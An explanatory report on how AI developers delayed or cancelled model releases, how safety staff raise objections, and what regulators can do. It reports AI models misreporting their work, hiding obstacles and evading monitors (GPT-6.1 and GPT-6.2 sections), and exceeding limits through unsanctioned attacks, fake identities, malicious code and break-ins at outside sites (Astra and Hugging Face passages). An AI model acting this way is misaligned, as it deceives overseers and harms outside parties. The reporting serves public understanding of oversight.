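These figures compare Astra with an older model, not with Astra as it was in early August, so they don't show how much the delay achieved. OpenAI later edited the system card to warn that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

Tests of Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, soon supported that caution. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reported. It created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the attacks concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had labelled as real. The delay gave users a better-protected product, but that doesn't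 show the product was safe enough to release.

OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot check its estimate that it delayed parts of the work for several weeks. The cost of the delay is even less clear. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, which would be very expensive to leave idle, though OpenAI may have used them for other work. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring Astra whenever it used tools for customers had a "significant compute cost", and expected the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

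### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive about what it had or hadn't done during a task and went beyond its instructions. For example, it used other companies' tools and services without asking permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Jain acknowledged that fixing this involves a trade-off, because a model trained to stay strictly within its task may give up as soon as it meets an obstacle. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model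 over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes her calling this "laziness".

Safety staff almost certainly supplied the findings, but it is much less clear who decided to cancel the launch. Jain explained the decision to the press, but neither she nor the researchers who raised the concerns can refuse a launch. Most likely, they recommended cancelling and management agreed. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have insisted on cancelling, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that any executive wanted to go ahead.

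### What OpenAI released in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model. The new model cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). Willison's price list also includes GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI had cancelled only the most powerful model of that generation.

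OpenAI had said it would keep using GPT-6.1's base model, the underlying system that is trained further to make a product. GPT-6.2 may therefore be a retrained version of the model that failed, though OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or ruled this out.

GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relayed a report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but could not tell which model the comparison was with. GPT-6.2 was also better at evading monitors in some tests and was the first model OpenAI had released that reached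 the High level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for hiding what it had done, but seven weeks later released another model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a similar measure. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than both. OpenAI may also have relied on other safeguards, since its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions. Or it may have lowered its standard for release. The press accounts of the cancellation include Jain's description of GPT-6.1 but no scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

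Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests and do harder work. GPT-6.2 did show more signs of recognising tests, which makes a steady score less reassuring.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight model

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, too dangerous to offer to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then to about 40 more organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. By June the programme covered 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

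Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos that month. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. The public waited about two months and got a more limited product. Anthropic lost some sales in the meantime, but it could still supply many of its most important customers. Members of a Discord group got around the restriction by guessing the model's web address and using a contractor's access.

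Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make such a decision together, and there is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the board forced it on them.

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The first delay, in June, was for research reasons. On 11 July, days before the revised launch date, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the revised date.

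The system card for gpt-oss describes how OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the High level. The delay may have given OpenAI more confidence in that conclusion, but there is little sign that it changed the model.

| Product | Finding | Who decided | Delay | Known cost | What came later |
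|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, 2025 | None announced; OpenAI wanted more tests | Altman announced it | About three weeks | None disclosed | gpt-oss, in August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking ability too dangerous for the public | Anthropic; no person named | About two months for the public | Sales to most customers; no figure | A safer version, in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability, later confirmed | Leadership cleared the release; unclear who ordered the delay | Several weeks | Paused training, extra monitoring; no total | Release with limited hacking features |
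| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | More deception; exceeded its instructions | OpenAI; no person or body named | Cancelled | No new Astra in October | GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

### Other reasons to hold a model back

Fear of lawsuits is the hardest motive to separate from concern about safety. Kobie noted that by late September OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. If OpenAI had then released a model that its own tests had found more likely to exceed its instructions, anyone harmed could have argued that the company knew of the danger. But even if lawyers made the decision, they made it because of what the safety tests had found.

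Publicity does not explain the GPT-6.1 decision well. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of trying to excite investors, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Some users also said they would switch to Anthropic. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where Gangwar thought the company might have announced the model. Publicity is a more plausible explanation for Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, because calling a model too dangerous for general use also advertises how capable it is.

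There is no public evidence that computing costs decided either case, though they could have played a part. Limiting Mythos to approved organisations also reduced the computing power Anthropic needed to serve it. OpenAI might have been glad to skip GPT-6.1 if a cheaper version was coming, but there is no public evidence that GPT-6.1 was unusually expensive to run.

The short wait for GPT-6.2 matters more. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. If it expected a successor within weeks, it gave up little by dropping GPT-6.1. The safety findings could still have been the real reason, but OpenAI might not make the same choice when it had more to lose. A case where it held back a model for six months while a competitor sold something better would be more informative.

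### Whether anyone forced the companies to wait

There is good evidence that safety findings changed three of these launches. GPT-6 Astra came with new restrictions, most customers could not use Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. The evidence for the open-weight model is weaker, because OpenAI said it needed to run tests but did not announce a result.

None of the four cases shows that a body independent of management forced the change. Showing that would require a record that the body objected while executives still wanted to launch, and that the executives then gave way. Kolter's two formal requests for delay are the closest to such evidence, though there is no sign that executives resisted them. He testified about the requests in May 2026, before the Astra delays, so they must have concerned earlier models, possibly including the open-weight model.

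### Who should make the decision

Jackson called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company, including OpenAI, for such decisions. Part of his argument is about OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and seemingly took weeks to tell officials after its agents accessed Australian medical data. The rest would apply even to a company with a perfect record, because every developer earns more by having the best model on the market and risks being overtaken if it holds back. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

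Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar objection to the August slowdown. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman, autonomous AI systems (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

A reader of Jackson's article replied that OpenAI had created the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. The strongest argument for this view is that the company knows the model best. OpenAI's staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 before the public heard of them, and a government office without access to the model could not have found them. A badly informed regulator might also block a useful product, including one that helps defenders repair their software.

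A company can share what it knows, so its knowledge is a strong reason to make it show its evidence to whoever decides, and a weaker reason to let it decide alone. The AI Security Institute found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's launch announcement had given users little reason to expect, although the institute published its findings 25 days after the release.

The reader is right that a company must be free to cancel its own product, and Jackson's proposal would still allow that. The reader and Jackson disagree about whether anyone else should also be able to block a release. If a release needed approval from both the company and a regulator, OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 by itself, but it would have had to persuade the regulator that GPT-6.2 was good enough.

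## What safety staff can do when they are overruled

The employees who test a model usually learn about its problems before any regulator does. When executives overrule them, they can complain to someone more senior or to the board, inform a regulator or an outside evaluator, publish their objections, or resign. Some have lost their jobs or risked a lot of money by doing so, and few have changed a product directly.

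### Complaints to executives and directors

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the start of their article. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

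The employees were overruled here, although on testing and not a launch, and the emails make the evidence for this fairly strong. They also seem to have been right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI replayed the events through its new monitoring system, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked, because its designers already knew what an attack looked like, but even a few hours' notice would have helped.

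The two employees risked little by sending the emails, but the emails had no effect. Talking to the Times without permission had more. Members of Congress wrote that OpenAI had left the warnings out when it answered their questions about the break-in on 31 August. Nobody has said publicly whether either employee also approached the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which could have required better monitoring.

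Going to the board can be riskier for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, shared a memo with directors in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and mentioned the memo when it dismissed him in April 2024. OpenAI denied that his complaints to the board led to his dismissal. It accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

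Seniority makes a big difference. As chief technology officer, Mira Murati checked what Altman, the chief executive, had told her with another executive, and got a model reviewed as a result. A junior researcher who doubted Altman could hardly have done the same.

### The 2024 resignations

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

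The promise could have meant 20% every year or 20% spread over four years, which is 5% a year, so the team could have received far less than it expected without OpenAI clearly breaking its word. OpenAI broke up the team within days of the resignations. In August Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the whole company, which is much easier to meet because it can include work that other teams were already doing.

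Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders had to reassure the public about safety after senior staff resigned. The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticised the company. The resignations may well have sped up that decision, although OpenAI had also just begun training a new frontier model, which could explain the timing.

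The resignations also left fewer people to object to the next launch. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Later teams did not last long either. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the company disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has argued for placing safety staff inside the research organisation. They might hear about problems sooner there, but they would depend more on the people whose work they check.

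A famous researcher loses relatively little by resigning. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned, and Sutskever founded his own company. Someone less well known may give up valuable shares without drawing any attention to their reasons for leaving.

Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention than most. He left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training new models there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his resignation letter on X drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the New York City Council also invited him to testify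 alongside AI companies. But Coxon was warning about the whole race to build more powerful AI, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed a product because of his letter.

### How OpenAI's non-disparagement terms ended

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so they could not warn colleagues who had yet to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about it because he had refused to sign.

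Vox published OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to former employees' shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. Few disclosures by AI company staff have worked so quickly. This one probably did because the terms were hard to defend and OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping them.

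In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and asked companies not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

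OpenAI employees also complained anonymously to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies from obstructing reports to it. Five senators then asked Altman whether OpenAI's agreements had stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News. Anonymity protected the employees from retaliation, but it also makes it hard to trace what their complaint achieved.

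Signing a public letter is safer for staff when many colleagues sign too. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. OpenAI could not have dismissed them all without badly damaging itself.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

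OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

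Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, which they failed to do. They said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

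Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. According to the letter, directors and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, Constantin wrote. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It may have been especially worried about leaks because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting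 room. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company without permission, and they deny being the source for a news article about the design of GPT-6 Astra.

Both accounts could be partly true. Disappearing messages might break a reasonable rule about keeping records even if they contained no secrets, and OpenAI can't check what was in them. But the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they worked on it, and Korbak could not have done his job without talking to METR. The company also seems to have given Korbak and Wang different reasons, so the three dismissals may not share one explanation. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by stating which rule each person broke.

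The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI included METR in its new outside assessments. The effect on employees is harder to judge. Kokotajlo had already told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AI risks. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. Even if he made that promise, an employee who heard three different stories about the October dismissals might still decide to say less to an evaluator.

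### What studies of staff have found

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies, and about 40 hours of observing talks and workshops. Ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and often keen to help, but struggled to get attention for anything that might delay a launch. They could rarely express the benefit of their work in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also separated them from the people they had persuaded.

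The companies gave these employees little authority, so they had to rely on persuasion and take a personal risk when they objected. Ali and colleagues found this especially damaging for people from marginalised groups. Their interviewees worked for companies with about 6,000 or more employees, so the study provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which were far smaller in 2022.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents. Their concerns ranged from minor bugs to whether their industry should exist. Their employers' incentives and fear for their own positions limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often failed to resolve their concerns. The study included charities and companies outside the technology industry, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

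*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews to argue that companies give too much weight to ethical concerns that staff can measure. This may help explain why OpenAI trusted its figures over expert testers who thought an update to GPT-4o felt wrong.

These studies depend on volunteers, so they can't show how often companies punish people for objecting. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People who had suffered for raising a concern may have been more afraid to talk than others, or more eager, so their share of the interviews could be much lower or higher than their share of everyone approached. The interviews are better evidence of how objections fail than of how often they do. They also give only the employee's side, and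 some of the objections may have been wrong.

IT Brew (2026) reported that more than half of the 421 software developers in a larger 2024 survey regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, but few of them are likely to work at the leading AI companies. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of safety staff at those companies. It would be especially useful to know how many of them had withheld an objection because they feared for their jobs.

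### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower directive to cover violations of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, as applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| People it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a violation through work |
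| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Violations of the AI Act |
| Whom they may tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | An internal channel or a public authority |
| Telling the public | No protection | Protection if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent |

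SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law would probably not protect staff who objected to OpenAI's adult mode or Meta's romantic chatbots, though an older California law protects employees who report anything they suspect is illegal.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety rules they publish, so safety staff can report an override that breaks those rules. But if a company's rules let the chief executive accept a risk, overruling the staff might not violate anything. The company therefore has some control over what its employees can safely report.

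Neither law protects a disclosure just because it goes to an outside evaluator. Under SB 53, the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were probably protected if they reasonably feared a catastrophe, but Korbak's conversations with METR would not be. This gap is odd because an evaluator can often understand a technical warning faster than a government lawyer can. California could close it by protecting disclosures to evaluators the company has engaged.

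An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But a lawsuit can take years, so it is more likely to compensate the employee than to stop a launch. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter, which could help a body like the SSC.

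There is little evidence yet that anyone has used these protections. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes a warning by current and former employees but relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law. The state complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. A protected informant would be most useful in that situation. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports, so outsiders may learn whether any have been made.

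The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, months before protection against retaliation began. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but if an American company fired them for it, they would probably find it hard to get their job back under European law.

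## Regulators with power over AI products

Regulators differ in what they can do about a problem that safety staff report. Some can only demand information. Others can also fine a company after a product causes harm, order it to change or withdraw a product, or block a product before its launch. Only this last power is strictly a veto over a release, but a company that expects an order may delay the launch before receiving one.

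### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for the most advanced of them. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the enforcement.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, *Article 92* lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, issued in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. Testers may get as much access as the developer's own employees, and the Commission may require the developer to switch off logs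 that would reveal what the testers did. A developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's requests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall also reaches customers who have the product. A recall could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but would hardly work for an open-weight model like gpt-oss.

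The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer that expected to earn more than that from a model might keep selling it and pay the fine, just as a company might pay damages for ignoring its ethics board.

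The July rules contain a stronger power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the developer has responded. The Commission reportedly can't evaluate a model until the model is on the market. But developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it could have grounds for suspicion before a launch.

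This power is the closest thing in EU law to a veto over the release of an advanced model, though it may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission based the July rules on two articles that let it settle the details of evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that banning a model goes beyond those details. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power, so no court has had to rule on it.

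The EU also amended the Act in July. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office became the only supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT. The amended *Article 75* also gives the office supervision of AI that is part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X.

For these products, the new Article 75a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can't enter offices outside the EU, but they can order a company to preserve its documents and explain how its system works.

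The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The first inquiries under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their duties. Mätzler represents AI developers in Europe and had found the office very cooperative until then.

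OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain the summer's break-ins to the AI Office. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had given the office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

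On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations might open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By then, 138 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack.

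The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Its case would probably be stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe, because the developer's duty to manage that model's risks had already begun. If the exemption covers both break-ins, the Commission, the EU's most powerful AI regulator, can do little about testing, which is when these models did harm.

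The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to dangerous models. The European Commission lists two former OpenAI researchers, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, among the members, so the office can call on people who know how an AI company works.

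But the AI Office can't investigate incidents it doesn't hear about. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The European Commission has not publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where talks are not enough. A developer may well have changed a model after such a talk, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

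### Privacy authorities and chatbot launches

European data protection authorities can order a company to stop using people's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A chatbot can't operate without handling what its users type, so such an order can take it offline.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order to OpenAI at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on Italians' data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking Italian users to confirm their age.

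There is unusually good evidence that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, changed ChatGPT. Its order was public, OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy because of it, and the new features matched the Garante's conditions. But the change was modest, because a child could still give a false age and nobody required OpenAI to retrain the model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission delayed the launch of a Google product without issuing an order. Google planned to launch Bard, its first chatbot, in the EU in June 2023. In the week of the planned launch, the commission said it had not received a detailed briefing or Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until 13 July, added privacy information and controls, and agreed to report back three months later.

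Ireland's data protection authority had real power over when Google launched Bard, even though the GDPR did not require its approval. Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the same authority could have stopped the service the day after launch. The authority also asked for a document that Google had not supplied, which made the missing evidence a reason to wait.

Meta's case is harder to interpret. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked the company to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed, and said it could not yet launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because the product would be second-rate without local data. But in March 2025 it launched a version there that it had not trained on those users' data.

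The regulator clearly stopped the training for a time, since Meta did not resume it until May 2025. It is less clear whether the regulator also stopped the assistant's launch. Meta later released the assistant without the data, which suggests that it could have done so earlier and that it blamed regulators partly to put pressure on them.

These authorities have less influence over a company that doesn't need to stay on good terms with them. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulators had much of their power over OpenAI and Google because both companies wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

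### The response to Grok's image tools

When Grok began editing photographs on X to undress people, regulators in several countries acted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced one into xAI on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped Grok from making such edits.

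Regulators very probably hastened the change, although X did not say which government had persuaded it, and public anger alone might have been enough. X at first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and it went further only after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X gave them assurances.

Reuters reporters tested Grok in early February, after the fix, and found that it still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people even when told that those people had not consented. A government that restores access based on a company's promise needs to check whether the company has kept it.

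Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. But it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

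Besides punishing the company, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Office can now act against the tool that makes the images as well as the platform that spreads them. But the ban came nearly a year after the scandal, and X had changed the product within weeks.

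### Approval before release in China and India

China is the clearest example of a government that can block a chatbot before launch. Its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, regulators apply this requirement to general chatbots.

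A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining the state to discrimination and breach of privacy. The company then samples 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The company submits its results to the internet regulator, whose local offices may test the model themselves.

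Officially this is a registration, but a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without completing it, so the regulator has a veto. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after receiving approval. Approval doesn't explain the whole five-month wait, because Baidu spent some of that time on development and the rules took effect only in August.

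By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It does not publish how many it refused or how many companies changed a model in order to pass, so it is hard to judge from the number of approvals how strict the process is. The standard mainly covers what a chatbot may say, and much of that is political censorship. It provides little protection against a model that is good at hacking. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, so OpenAI could have run the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in without registering anything.

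On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still in testing. Local and foreign entrepreneurs and investors objected. On 15 March the ministry dropped the requirement and recommended labels warning users that such models might be wrong, BTW Media reported. The 1 March advice was not legally binding, and there is no public record of India refusing a model under it.

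India announced an approval requirement before it had a test for companies to pass or an office to run one. China also began with a vague rule, but its internet regulator already had years of experience controlling online services.

### What California and New York require

No American state can block an advanced model before release. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

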